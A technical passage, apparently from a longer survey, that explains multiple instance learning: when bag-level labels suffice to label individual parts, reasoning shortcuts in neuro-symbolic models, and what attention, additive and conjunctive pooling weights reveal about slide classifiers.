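Doran and Ray show that an ordinary algorithm can nevertheless rank parts very well. With enough data, it learns to estimate c(x), the rate at which a part carries a positive label. That rate is 1 for every positive part and at most 1 − γ for every negative one, so sorting parts by their true c(x) would put all the positive parts on top, with an AUC of 1. An estimate that is always within γ/2 of the true value would do the same, because every positive part would score above 1 − γ/2 and every negative part below it.

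Classifying the parts requires a cutoff, and the right cutoff depends on γ, which nobody knows. At γ = 0.1, a negative part may carry a positive label 90 percent of the time. The usual cutoff of 0.5 then labels it positive, although it ranks correctly below the positive parts.

In their 2014 paper, Doran and Ray tested this on artificial points in a plane, with a straight line separating positive points from negative ones. They mislabeled each negative point with probability 1 − γ, trained a standard linear classifier, and looked for the smallest training set that reached an AUC of 0.95 in at least half of 100 attempts. They found one for every value of γ they tried. But at γ = 0.1, the accuracy of the same classifiers never rose above 50.2 percent, however large the training set. The line divides the points about equally, so a model that labels nearly every point positive gets about this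 accuracy.

The ranking guarantee is more expensive than the one for labeling parts. Let q be the share of positive or of negative parts, whichever is smaller, and let ε be the permitted shortfall of the AUC from 1. The sufficient number of examples grows with

$$\frac{1}{(\varepsilon\gamma q)^4}$$

apart from logarithms and a factor for the flexibility of the candidate rules. Halving γ multiplies this by 16. In the experiment with artificial points, the required training set also grew as a power of 1/γ when all negative points had the same noise rate. It grew more slowly when only some of them reached the maximum.

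On real data, single-instance learning does well on average but sometimes does very badly. Doran and Ray compared five methods on 45 data sets with labeled parts. Single-instance learning had the best average rank for AUC on parts and came first on 21 sets. On seven of the 20 newsgroup sets, however, its AUC was below 0.76 while another method's was above 0.90. On one of these it scored 0.454, worse than chance, while the best method scored 0.940. The likely reason is a small q, since only about 2 percent of the posts in newsgroup data of this kind are positive. In an earlier test on 12 sets of photographs, single-instance learning matched the best of the other methods on AUC but had poor accuracy.

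A program that colors every patch above a cutoff can therefore be badly wrong even if it ranks the patches nearly perfectly, whereas one that shows only its top-ranked patch doesn't need the cutoff.

### What additional negative bags can do

A developer can raise γ by collecting more negative bags. Kozdoba, Moroshko and colleagues (2018), in *Multi Instance Learning For Unbalanced Data*, work out how much this helps single-instance learning. Let B be the number of negative bags for each positive bag, and let ρ be the frequency of a negative part among the negative parts of positive bags, divided by its frequency in negative bags. A part that is equally common in both has ρ = 1. If positive parts are few and the data are plentiful, the trained model gives this negative part a score of about

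$$\frac{1}{1 + B/\rho}$$

and gives every positive part a score of 1. The usual cutoff of 0.5 labels the negative part correctly as long as ρ is no greater than B.

Their example comes from COCO, a public collection of photographs with captions. For every caption that mentions a car, about 30 do not, so B is about 30. Traffic lights are more common in photographs of cars, but the model would still label them correctly if they were up to 30 times as common there. With the same cutoff but equal numbers of positive and negative photographs, the model would mislabel any object even slightly more common alongside cars. The imbalance, which people usually regard as a nuisance, therefore protects against misleading parts.

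It does not protect against a perfect decoy. If forks never appear in negative photographs, ρ is infinite and no value of B helps. Adding ten thousand photographs of empty fields would increase B but give the model no information about forks, whereas a few dozen photographs of forks without spoons might be enough.

Kozdoba and colleagues also find that the model has to be flexible enough to represent these scores. They built artificial bags of 100 parts, with one positive part in each positive bag and 20 negative bags for every positive one. They made one kind of negative part more common in positive bags. Although a straight line could separate the positive parts from the rest, a linear model trained on bag labels had an average precision of only 0.21, on a scale of ranking quality from 0 to 1. A network with one small hidden layer scored 1. A method that corrects for label noise scored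 only 0.30 and 0.23 with the two models, because it assumes that positive and negative bags contain the same mix of negative parts.

Their setup had no correct labels for the patches of the COCO photographs, so they could measure only the verdicts on whole photographs. Single-instance learning had a mean average precision of 0.26 over all caption words, compared with 0.30 for a method that combines the patches of each photograph during training. These figures are compatible with their theory but don't show whether the model found the cars.

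### When the computation is too hard

Even with enough examples, a computer may not be able to find a good rule in reasonable time. Sabato and Tishby recount a 1998 result by Auer and colleagues about the boxes that Dietterich and colleagues used for molecules. If bags may have any distribution, no algorithm can learn these boxes in time that grows only as a power of both the bag size and the number of measurements, unless the problem classes RP and NP are equal. Most computer scientists doubt that they are.

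The proof encodes a logical formula in bags. The formula is true if at least one of its clauses is true. Each bag represents one assignment of true or false to the variables and contains one part for each clause. A part is positive if the assignment makes its clause true. If an assignment makes the first clause true and the second false, the part for the second clause is negative. That part occurs only in this bag, which is positive because of the first clause, so c(x) = 1 for a negative part and γ = 0, as with the fork. Doran and Ray find the same feature in the other hardness proofs they examine, and they conjecture that such cases are what make learning from bags difficult.

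Even when γ is positive, Simon's strategy of rejecting everything seen in a negative bag is NP-hard for some sets of rules, so no fast algorithm for it is known and probably none exists. The case of independent parts looks better. Diochnos, Sloan and Turán (2012) note that everything known to be efficiently learnable from ordinary labels is also known to be efficiently learnable with one-sided random noise, and Blum and Kalai's reduction extends this to bags of independent parts. But Goel and Klivans (2017) write in *Learning Neural Networks with Two Nonlinear Layers in Polynomial Time* that algorithms for one-sided noise are not known even for simple sets of rules. The two statements are compatible only if Goel and Klivans mean a less regular kind of noise.

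Goel and Klivans avoid the problem by predicting only the labels of whole bags. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time and allows the parts of a bag to depend on one another, provided that the probability of a positive label rises smoothly with the average score of the parts. The guarantee covers the labels of future bags but not the labels of their parts.

Finding a rule that fits the data can be computationally hard even when the labels are more informative. In *learning from label proportions*, a related problem, the learner knows what share of each bag is positive. For a bag of two, this reveals both labels unless exactly one part is positive. *Hardness of Learning Boolean Functions from Label Proportions* (2024) proves that even when bags have at most two parts and the true labels follow a simple "or" rule, it is NP-hard to find an "and" of a fixed number of "or" clauses that matches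 any fixed fraction of the bags.

### Parts that depend on their neighbors

The standard MIL assumption does not require parts to be independent, although *In-Context Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) describes the original formulation of MIL as assuming that they are. Doran and Ray's theorem on labeling parts does not require independence within a bag either. It draws one part from each bag, so relations between parts of the same bag affect it only through γ. The theorem does require that a part's label depend on that part alone.

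*Synthetic Data Reveals Generalization Gaps in Correlated Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) studies bags in which a single part can be ambiguous. Each part is a list of noisy measurements. A positive bag contains a run of R adjacent parts, at a random position, in which some measurements are shifted upward by Δ. The run resembles a lesion that spans several neighboring CT slices. Because the noise overlaps with the shift, no rule that uses only one part at a time can label all the parts correctly, whatever the value of γ.

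The paper derives the best possible estimate of the bag's label when the data-generating process is known. To get this estimate, it scores how well the measurements fit a run at each possible position and adds up the scores. Dividing each score by the total gives the probability that the run starts at that position, given that the bag is positive, so the same scores also locate the evidence. Longer runs make the evidence much clearer. If one shifted part differs from an unshifted one by one standard deviation of the noise, comparing single parts gives an AUC of 0.76. Comparing nine adjacent shifted parts with nine unshifted ones triples the separation and raises the AUC to 0.98.

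A trained model doesn't know this process and has to learn it from bag labels. Newer networks therefore let the parts of a bag influence one another's scores, which raises a separate question about whether a part's score still describes that part. *LadderMIL* (2025) restates a necessary condition for this on the network's design. *In-Context Multiple Instance Learning* warns that models trained on labeled bags from a single task are prone to shortcuts, especially when data are scarce. γ suggests one reason. If 10 percent of a negative part's appearances are in negative bags and the training data contain it only ten times, there is a 35 percent chance that all ten are in positive bags, in which case the labels give the model no more basis for rejecting that part than for rejecting the fork.

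## When the verdict depends on a combination of parts

Under the standard assumption, one positive part is enough to make a bag positive. Other verdicts depend on several parts together, as the total on a receipt depends on all the prices. If the rule connecting the parts to the verdict is known, a network can sometimes learn to label the parts from verdicts alone.

In one task, each bag contains two images, each showing a handwritten 0 or 1, and the verdict is the sum of the two digits. A network that processes each image separately can learn to recognize both digits from these verdicts, without labels for individual images. The sum is 0 only if both digits are 0, so the network can learn what a 0 looks like from bags with the verdict 0. A bag with the verdict 1 contains one 0, which the network can now recognize, so the other image must be a 1.

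In the other task, the verdict is whether the two digits differ. The table shows what happens if the network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

| True digits | Sum | Sum after the swap | Differ? | Differ after the swap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | No | No |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | No | No |

The swap makes every digit and two of the sums wrong, but every answer to "do they differ?" is still correct. A photograph of a fork without a spoon could show that the fork is a decoy, but testing more pairs on this question can't reveal the swap, because the table already contains every combination.

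### Reasoning shortcuts

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) discusses both tasks as examples for the theory of *reasoning shortcuts*. The theory comes from neuro-symbolic AI, where a network labels the parts and an explicit rule computes the verdict from those labels. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a way of labeling parts that fits the training verdicts as well as any model can but does not match the true labels. Better training on the same verdicts can't remove the shortcut, because the true labels would fit no better.

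Their practical example is a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports a red light whenever it detects a pedestrian will stop the car at the right times, but it will give "red light" as the reason even on a street with no traffic lights. If engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will fail to stop for pedestrians.

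The number of shortcuts can be counted before anyone trains a model. Let g be the true labels of all the parts in a bag, and let β be the rule, so that β(g) is the verdict. A relabeling α replaces the true labels with the ones a network would give. It goes unnoticed if it leaves every verdict in the data unchanged, so the number of shortcuts is

$$\sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the data}\} \; - \; 1$$

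The sum runs over the set 𝒜 of relabelings that the network can represent. The indicator 𝟙 is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, and the final −1 removes the correct labeling from the count.

In the task "do they differ?", a network that processes both images at once can read each of the four digit pairs as any of the four, which gives 4⁴ = 256 possible relabelings. The verdict is always correct if the network reads equal pairs as equal pairs and different pairs as different pairs. This is true of 2² × 2² = 16 relabelings, of which 15 are shortcuts. If the network reads each image separately, the only shortcut is swapping 0 and 1. The sum has three shortcuts when the network processes both images at once, because it can confuse "0, 1" with "1, 0", and none when it reads them separately.

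The number of unnoticed relabelings grows very fast with more labels. If M combinations of labels lead to the same verdict, they multiply that number by Mᴹ. For example, ten pairs of digits add up to 9, so for a network that processes both images together, the verdict 9 alone multiplies the number by ten billion.

These shortcuts occur in practice. Marconato and colleagues trained three neuro-symbolic systems (DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks) on data with every possible combination of parts. One task was to add two digits, and the other was to tell whether the sum of three bits is odd. They collected 30 nearly perfect models for each system and task. When the models processed all the parts together, every model learned a shortcut on the bit task, and 83 to 100 percent did on the digit task, depending on the system. No model learned a shortcut when it read each part separately.

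Marconato and colleagues report in their overview that when the count is zero, a model that fits the verdicts as well as possible also labels the parts correctly. The theorem assumes that the model can't become more confident in a verdict by splitting probability between labelings that lead to different verdicts. It also assumes unlimited data, parts whose labels are clear from the input, and a rule that gives one verdict for each combination.

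*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) supplies software that estimates the count for larger tasks. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) addresses the simpler problem of whether any shortcut exists. It shows that checking for swaps of two labels is not enough to rule out shortcuts. For example, if the verdict is the last digit of the sum of two digits, swapping any two labels changes some verdicts, but adding 5 to every digit (wrapping around to 0 after 9) changes none.

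### The ambiguity condition

*On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* (Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, 2023) gives a condition that is easier to check. It assumes that a single network reads all M parts of a bag, one at a time, and that the parts are drawn independently from one source. The rule must then give different verdicts for a bag whose parts all have one label and a bag whose parts all have another, such as all 3s and all 7s.

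The condition is necessary because the source might produce only copies of one image. If the network mislabels that image and the verdict is still correct, no amount of data will reveal the mistake. Wang and colleagues work out the first three rules in the table, and the others follow from the definition.

| Rule | Verdicts when all labels are 0, all are 1, and so on | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|
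| Sum of M digits | 0, M, 2M, … | Yes |
| Product of M digits | 0, 1, 2ᴹ, … | Yes |
| Do two bits differ? | No, no | No |
| Is the sum of three bits odd? | No, yes | Yes |
| Is at least one part positive? | No, yes | Yes |
| Last digit of the sum of two digits | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 0, … | No |

The condition is also sufficient, and a short argument shows why. Suppose the network misreads 3 as 7 on a share q of all images. The chance that all M images in a bag are misread 3s is qᴹ, and the condition ensures that every such bag gets a wrong verdict. The share of wrong verdicts is therefore at least qᴹ, which gives

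$$q \le (\text{share of wrong verdicts})^{1/M}$$

If 1 percent of verdicts are wrong, the guarantee limits each kind of confusion to 10 percent of images for bags of two, but only to 40 percent for bags of five. The standard assumption meets the condition, but for large bags of independent parts the guarantee is very weak, much as γ was tiny for such bags. The guarantee is stronger for sums because changing any one digit always changes the sum. Wang and colleagues prove that the error on parts is then at most proportional to the error on verdicts. If a rule fails the condition, all the verdicts can be right while all the part labels are wrong.

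Independent draws matter here because they eventually produce every combination of the available parts. Without them, even sums can have shortcuts. Suppose the only training pairs are 4 and 5, with the sum 9, and 3 and 2, with the sum 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right while misreading all four digits.

### Correct verdicts from misread digits

A benchmark called MNIST-EvenOdd creates this situation on purpose. Its training data contain only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of handwritten digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network can mistake even digits for odd ones, and odd for even, and still get every training sum right.

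In *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025), Semantic Loss got 97.4 percent of the sums right on this benchmark but only 0.33 percent of the digits, compared with the 10 percent expected from random guessing. On test pairs whose digit combinations were absent from training, it got only 0.05 percent of the sums right. A shortcut can therefore be detected from verdicts alone if the test contains new combinations of parts. The benchmark's designers chose the pairs so that shortcuts would exist, so these figures show how bad the problem can be but don't measure how common it is.

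*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) reports both verdict accuracy and digit accuracy on small Sudoku boards. Each board has 16 handwritten digits of four kinds, and the verdict is whether the board is valid. Validity depends only on which cells contain the same digit, so a network can consistently mislabel the digits and still judge every board correctly. There are 24 ways to assign the four labels, and all but the correct one are shortcuts. Two methods that had no labeled digits judged about 75 percent of the boards correctly but read only 27 and 32 percent of the digits correctly. Assigning the labels at random would get 25 percent of the digits right on average.

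A stripped-down variant of Galván-López and colleagues' method had the opposite problem. It read 90 percent of the digits correctly but judged only 60 percent of the boards correctly. If its errors were independent, it would read all 16 digits correctly on about 18.5 percent of boards (0.9¹⁶). Assuming that half the boards are valid and that misread digits almost never make an invalid board look valid, it should judge about 59 percent of boards correctly, close to the actual figure. Unlike these scattered errors, consistently renaming the digits doesn't change any verdicts. Someone who compared these models by their verdicts would choose one that misreads about 70 percent of the digits.

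### What the remedies fix

We can compare remedies exactly using the example with two training pairs. A network can read the 4 and the 5 in ten ways that add up to 9, and the 3 and the 2 in six ways that add up to 5. Altogether, 60 readings give the right sums, and one of them is correct. The table shows how many remain when a network that reads each image separately has more information.

| Additional information | Readings left |
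|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Different digits must receive different labels | 36 |
| Which digit in each pair is larger | 15 |
| One image labeled "5" | 6 |
| The product of each pair | 4 |
| The product, and which digit is larger | 1 |
| One image labeled "5" and one labeled "3" | 1 |
| The sums of two more pairs, 5 with 5 and 5 with 3 | 1 |

**Several tasks.** A second task with the same parts helps if it rules out the relabelings that the first one allows. In this example, the sum and product together leave four readings, because exchanging 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, changes neither result. The overview by Marconato and colleagues incorrectly states that only the correct reading is left. Adding a task that asks which digit is larger rules out the other three. The 2023 experiments used a different set of three pairs. Models trained only on sums had an F1 score on digits of about 0 out of 100,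 those trained only on products scored between 38 and 78, and those trained on both scored between 98 and 100. This method requires somebody to supply verdicts for the second task.

**Reconstruction.** Developers can add a second network that must redraw the input from the labels and some information about handwriting style. It can't do this well if different digits share a label. The remedy therefore targets shortcuts like the one in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025), where the verdict is whether a sum is odd and a network labels every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. It does nothing against a swap, because different digits still get different labels. When Marconato and colleagues used only this remedy on MNIST-EvenOdd, the F1 score on digits stayed at 0.1 or below for all three systems. Street scenes are also much harder to redraw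 than digits.

A few labeled parts can be enough to teach a network to identify parts correctly, depending on how the network uses the labels. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) gave DeepProbLog one labeled example of each kind of part, which raised its F1 score on parts from 4 to 96 on MNIST-EvenOdd and from 25 to 94 on a task with geometric figures. In the Sudoku experiment, one labeled image per digit raised the share of correctly read digits to about 99 percent, and about 90 percent of the verdicts were right.

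Both methods classify a part by its distance from the labeled examples, so each example influences how the network classifies every similar part. In the 2023 experiments on MNIST-EvenOdd, Marconato and colleagues instead penalized ordinary networks for mistakes on labeled digits. With this penalty alone, the three systems' F1 scores on digits were 0.1, 21.5 and 0.2. When the networks were also rewarded for using the whole range of labels, two systems scored 88 and 99, but Semantic Loss scored only 42.

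Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove their guarantee under the assumption that each kind of part forms its own cluster in the network's internal representation. This is plausible for digits but less so for objects in traffic. On real driving scenes, DeepProbLog scored 71.4 for its verdicts, which were permitted actions such as stopping, and 39.4 for the 21 scene features those verdicts depended on. After Marconato and colleagues added labels for those features, the feature score rose to 60.5, but the verdict score fell to 68.2.

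If the data can't determine a label, a model's output can at least reflect that uncertainty. In the example with two pairs, a model that gave all 60 readings equal weight would assign a probability of 10 percent to each possible label for an image of a 4. BEARS approximates this by training several networks, pushing them toward different shortcuts, and averaging their predictions. Where the networks label a part differently, the average is uncertain.

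*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* compares the confidence of neurosymbolic models with their accuracy on MNIST-EvenOdd. For Semantic Loss the average gap was 82 percentage points, because it gave high confidence to digit labels that were nearly always wrong. BEARS reduced the gap to 35 points, but its accuracy on digits stayed below 0.5 percent. The paper's own method builds up the labels of a bag step by step, so that they can depend on one another. It reduced the gap to 3 points and labeled 20 percent of the digits correctly. Most of its labels are still wrong, but its confidence is a much better guide to which ones to distrust.

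For this to work, the predicted labels have to depend on one another. Suppose the verdict is that two bits differ, and nothing indicates which one is the 1. The model should give "0, 1" and "1, 0" a probability of one half each. A model that predicts each image's label independently can only give each bit a one-half probability of being 1. It then also gives a probability of one half to the two bits being equal, which contradicts the verdict.

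People can also use this kind of uncertainty to choose which parts to label. According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, labeling the parts BEARS is least certain about removes shortcuts with fewer labels than choosing parts by an ordinary model's confidence, which is often just as high for misread parts as for correct ones.

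## How neural networks combine parts, and what their weights reveal

In the digit tasks, people supplied the rule that turns part labels into a verdict. A slide classifier usually has to learn that rule as well. It converts each patch k into a list of numbers hₖ, called the patch's features, and then combines the lists of all n patches into one verdict, a step called *pooling*. The type of pooling determines which numbers the network computes for each patch, and so what a program can display as evidence.

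### Five kinds of pooling

All five designs contain a classifier p, a small network that turns features into a score. Here, a score above 0 means "tumor".

Instance pooling applies p to each patch and takes the largest score or the average. The largest score matches the standard assumption, but Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, warn that such a network is hard to train. Each training step corrects only the patch with the highest score. They reject the average outright. If 50 of 10,000 patches score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.005.

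Embedding pooling first combines the patches' features, by averaging each feature over all patches or taking its largest value, and then applies p once to the result. The network doesn't have to learn to label single patches, which is hard without patch labels, and earlier work had recommended the design for its better verdicts. However, the network gives no score to any single patch. If it uses largest values, the combined list may take different features from different patches, so it may not describe any patch on the slide.

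Ilse and colleagues proposed attention pooling as a compromise. It replaces the plain average of the features with a weighted average, Σ aₖhₖ, in which the network computes the weights:

$$a_k = \frac{\exp\{w^\top \tanh(V h_k)\}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\{w^\top \tanh(V h_j)\}}$$

The network learns the numbers in w and V. The expression in braces is a raw attention score for one patch, and dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1. For example, raw scores of 1.1 and 0 give weights of 0.75 and 0.25. A variant called gated attention multiplies the tanh term by a second learned factor between 0 and 1, which allows more complicated patterns.

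Programs often display these weights as a heat map. Ilse and colleagues call the weights a proxy for patch scores and say that positive instances in a positive bag should ideally receive high weights. The formula doesn't guarantee this. The weights add up to 1 even on a healthy slide, so its heat map also has a brightest patch.

The last two designs go back to applying p to each patch but keep the weights. *Additive MIL* (Javed, Juyal and colleagues, 2022) multiplies each patch's features by its weight, applies p to the result and adds up the scores. Conjunctive pooling applies p to the unweighted features and then takes the weighted average of the scores.

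The table shows an example slide with two patches and one feature, h, the strength of the tumor signal. The tumor patch has h = 4 and weight 0.75, and the healthy patch has h = 0 and weight 0.25. The classifier is p(z) = z − 1.

| Pooling | Formula | Verdict score | Number to display for a patch | Tumor patch | Healthy patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance (largest) | max p(hₖ) | 3 | p(hₖ) | 3 | −1 |
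| Embedding (average) | p(Σ hₖ / n) | 1 | None | – | – |
| Attention | p(Σ aₖhₖ) | 2 | aₖ | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Additive | Σ p(aₖhₖ) | 1 | p(aₖhₖ) | 2 | −1 |
| Conjunctive | Σ aₖp(hₖ) | 2 | p(hₖ) | 3 | −1 |

Attention and conjunctive pooling give the same verdict score here because the classifier p is linear, meaning that it multiplies each feature by a constant and adds another constant. For any linear p, p(Σ aₖhₖ) equals Σ aₖp(hₖ), because the weights aₖ add up to 1. The two networks are therefore the same, and only the number displayed for each patch differs. *Rethinking Multiple-Instance Learning from Feature Space to Probability Space* (Du, Mao and colleagues, 2025) writes standard attention pooling with a linear classifier. Anyone who has such a network can get conjunctive scores from it by applying p to one patch at a time.

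The displayed numbers also mean different things. The conjunctive score p(hₖ) is the network's label for the patch. The additive score is the patch's contribution to this verdict. An attention weight is only the patch's share of the average.

### When the weights fall on the wrong patch

A network can give the correct verdict on every slide while nearly all of its attention falls on harmless tissue. Suppose a slide has one patch of tumor and one patch of fat, and the network records two features for each patch, tumor signal and fat signal. It then works in three steps.

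1. An early layer lets the patches exchange information. It replaces each patch's tumor signal with the largest tumor signal on the slide.
2. The attention layer computes the raw score of each patch as ten times its fat signal.
3. The classifier answers "tumor" if the weighted average of the tumor signal is above 0.5.

| | Tumor signal at first | Tumor signal after step 1 | Fat signal | Attention weight |
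|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumor patch | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.00005 |
| Fat patch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.99995 |

The weighted average is 1, so the verdict is "tumor". On a slide without tumor, every tumor signal is 0 and the verdict is "no tumor". After step 1 all patches have the same tumor signal, so the weights don't affect the verdict, and training on slide labels can't correct them.

Displaying a different number doesn't solve the problem. Conjunctive pooling would label the fat patch "tumor", because its features now contain the copied signal. Giving the network the fat patch in a bag by itself would reveal the error, since there would be no tumor signal to copy.

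TransMIL, the slide classifier with the very low overlap score on lymph-node slides, has layers that let patches exchange information before pooling. In *CAR-MIL*, Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) also found that TransMIL's verdicts were almost perfect, but it located tumors far less accurately than the other attention models they tested. Signals copied between patches would explain this, although the scores alone can't prove it.

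A high weight can be misleading even without any exchange between patches. Javed and colleagues give the example of benign mimics, which are normal tissue that looks like cancer. A network may need to give a mimic a high weight because the mimic is evidence against cancer. Suppose a tumor patch has a signal of +4 and a weight of 0.3, while a mimic has a signal of −1 and a weight of 0.7. If the classifier's verdict is "tumor" whenever the weighted average is positive, the verdict here is "tumor", because the average is 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5. The heat map would highlight the mimic, even though it counted as evidence against that verdict. The additive scores, +1.2 and −0.7, show the direction of each contribution.

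Low weights are no more reliable. According to *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025), patches with low attention can still contribute substantially to the prediction. In the example, for instance, the tumor patch had less than half the mimic's weight but contributed more. When a network chooses among several diagnoses, a patch's weight also doesn't indicate which one the patch supports.

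These distinctions help people look for the cause of a mistake. When a network called a benign lymph-node slide malignant, Javed and colleagues could not tell why from the attention map. The additive map highlighted a germinal center, a normal structure in lymph nodes, and they traced errors on several other slides to the same cause.

*xMIL* (Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, 2024) computes signed scores without changing the network. The method passes the output back through the layers, giving each input a share in proportion to its contribution. It treats attention weights as fixed numbers. The resulting patch scores add up to the output. In the network with the fat patch, the method should credit the tumor patch, because the copied signal came from there.

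A network wrongly classified a head and neck tumor as free of the virus HPV. An explanation method showed that the border of the tumor, where a pathologist saw a higher density of immune cells, pushed the prediction toward HPV, while the inside of the tumor pushed it more strongly the other way. The attention map did not separate the two areas.

### Which designs can learn to label parts

Jang and Kwon (2024), in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, try to prove which poolings can learn correct labels for parts. "Learnable" means that, with enough data, training will probably bring the error close to the lowest the design can reach. They assume that the network can learn to label bags, and they analyze independent parts separately from parts that may depend on one another.

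| Pooling | Learns parts if they are independent | Learns parts in general |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | Yes | No |
| Embedding | No | No |
| Attention | No | No |
| Additive | No | No |
| Conjunctive | Yes | Yes |

Instance pooling fails in the general case because, according to the paper's Theorem 5, it cannot learn even the bag labels without weights. The other negative results come from the requirement that a part's label depend only on that part's own features. Attention and additive pooling violate this requirement because they multiply the features by a weight that depends on the whole bag.

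In the first table, the tumor patch with h = 4 and weight 0.75 had an additive score of 2. If a more conspicuous tumor patch on the same slide takes 80 percent of the weight, the first patch's weight falls to 0.2 and its additive score becomes 0.2 × 4 − 1 = −0.2, even though the tissue is the same and its conjunctive score is still 3.

To test the theorems, Jang and Kwon put ten handwritten digits in each bag. A bag had label 1 if it contained both a 3 and a 5, label 2 if it contained a 1 but no 7, and label 3 if it contained both a 1 and a 7. All other bags had label 0. They trained each network ten times and reported averages without error bars. Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged over all classes.

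| Network | AUC, bags | AUC, digits | Macro-F1, bags | Macro-F1, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| Loss-Attention | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| SA-AbMILP | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| TransMIL | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| Additive pooling | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Conjunctive pooling | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.64 |

These networks have nearly the same AUC on bags, but they differ widely on single digits. TransMIL and SA-AbMILP, which both let parts exchange information before pooling, as in the example with the fat patch, are barely better than chance. Plain attention pooling, which doesn't mix the features, does better but is still far behind conjunctive pooling.

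Jang and Kwon also varied how evenly the networks spread their weights. As the weights became more even, the AUC on digits rose from 0.77 to 0.85 for additive pooling and stayed at about 0.95 for conjunctive pooling. This fits the explanation that unequal weights distort additive scores.

One weakness of the comparison is that Jang and Kwon do not say which number they took from each network as its label for a digit. This choice could matter a great deal for attention pooling, because a single attention weight can't show which of several classes a digit supports, while applying the classifier to the digit's own features can.

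Additive pooling was also much worse than attention pooling at labeling bags. In a separate run of the task, its macro-F1 was 0.53, compared with 0.77. Hense and colleagues had warned that additive models may perform poorly when the verdict depends on interactions between parts, as it does here. But conjunctive pooling also adds up the scores of single parts, and it reached 0.75, so adding up scores can't fully explain the low result. On three sets of tissue slides, Javed and colleagues found little or no loss from making attention pooling additive.

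### Information about position

Two theorems concern networks in which a part's features contain information from outside the part. One covers recurrent networks, which read the parts in sequence and carry information forward. The other covers positional encoding, which adds numbers representing a part's position in the sequence to its features. Jang and Kwon conclude that in both cases the network can't learn to label parts, even with conjunctive pooling. They suggest using such information only to compute the weights.

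The test used artificial web traffic data. Each bag was a series of measurements over time, and each part was one time point. The table gives NDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the network ranked the time points that justified the label.

| Where the network used the extra information | Positional encoding | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.676 | 0.676 |
| Only for the weights | 0.727 | 0.714 |
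| For the weights and the predictions | 0.665 | 0.620 |
| Only for the predictions | 0.642 | 0.523 |

The same information improved the ranking when it affected only the weights and made it worse when it affected the predictions. The harm from positional encoding is small, though, and the averages of ten runs again have no error bars. A second measure, based on how fast the network's output falls when the top-ranked time points are removed, showed the same pattern. It was 13.0 without extra information, 17.5 when the recurrent network affected only the weights, and 9.0 when it affected everything.

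This advice has a drawback when individual parts are ambiguous, as in the artificial data that imitated a lesion across neighboring CT slices. A network that evaluates each part only from its own features can't use the neighboring parts to resolve the ambiguity.

### Where the theorems fail

Jang and Kwon formally define the error on a part by comparing the network's output for that part with the label of the bag. By this definition, the correct output for a fat patch on a tumor slide is "tumor". Other passages in their paper, including the proof for instance pooling, use the part's own label instead, so what the theorems mean depends on which definition applies.

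Suppose again that a laboratory puts ink on every tumor slide and on no others. A conjunctive network whose classifier detects ink gets every verdict right. It calls every inked patch "tumor", which always matches the slide's label but contradicts the patch's own label when the ink covers healthy tissue. If the guarantee refers to slide labels, it allows the network to learn that ink is tumor. If it refers to patch labels, it is false because, as with the fork and the spoon, no kind of pooling can separate parts that always occur together.

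Jang and Kwon's condition for learning parts is that the lowest possible error on bags equals the sum, or weighted sum, of the lowest possible errors on parts. In the ink example, a perfect tumor detector would make no errors on bags or parts, so both sides are zero and the condition holds. But the ink detector also reaches the lowest possible error on bags. The argument has a gap because the condition only compares the two minimum errors, and doesn't establish whether a network that reaches one also reaches the other.

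The proof for the general case also misuses the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which limits how far a result is likely to stray from its average. Its constants bound how much each variable can change the result, but the proof treats them as average errors and sets them to about zero, which would make almost any deviation impossible.

The theorems also distinguish between attention and conjunctive pooling, though the two designs can be identical. With a linear classifier, they give the same verdicts and learn in the same way, provided both add up raw scores before converting them to probabilities. In that case, either both can learn the parts or neither can, and they differ only in which number people read out.

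The experiments are still good evidence that a score computed from a part's own features describes the part better than an attention weight does. Conjunctive pooling prevents labels from moving between patches, as long as no earlier layer has mixed their features. Whether the classifier learns to detect tumor or ink depends on the data, through γ, not on the pooling.

### Are additive scores Shapley values?

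Javed and colleagues make a stronger claim for additive scores, namely that they are proportional to Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For patches, let V(S) be the network's score when it has only the patches in the set S. The Shapley value of patch k is

$$\varphi_k = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[V(S \cup \{k\}) - V(S)\bigr]$$

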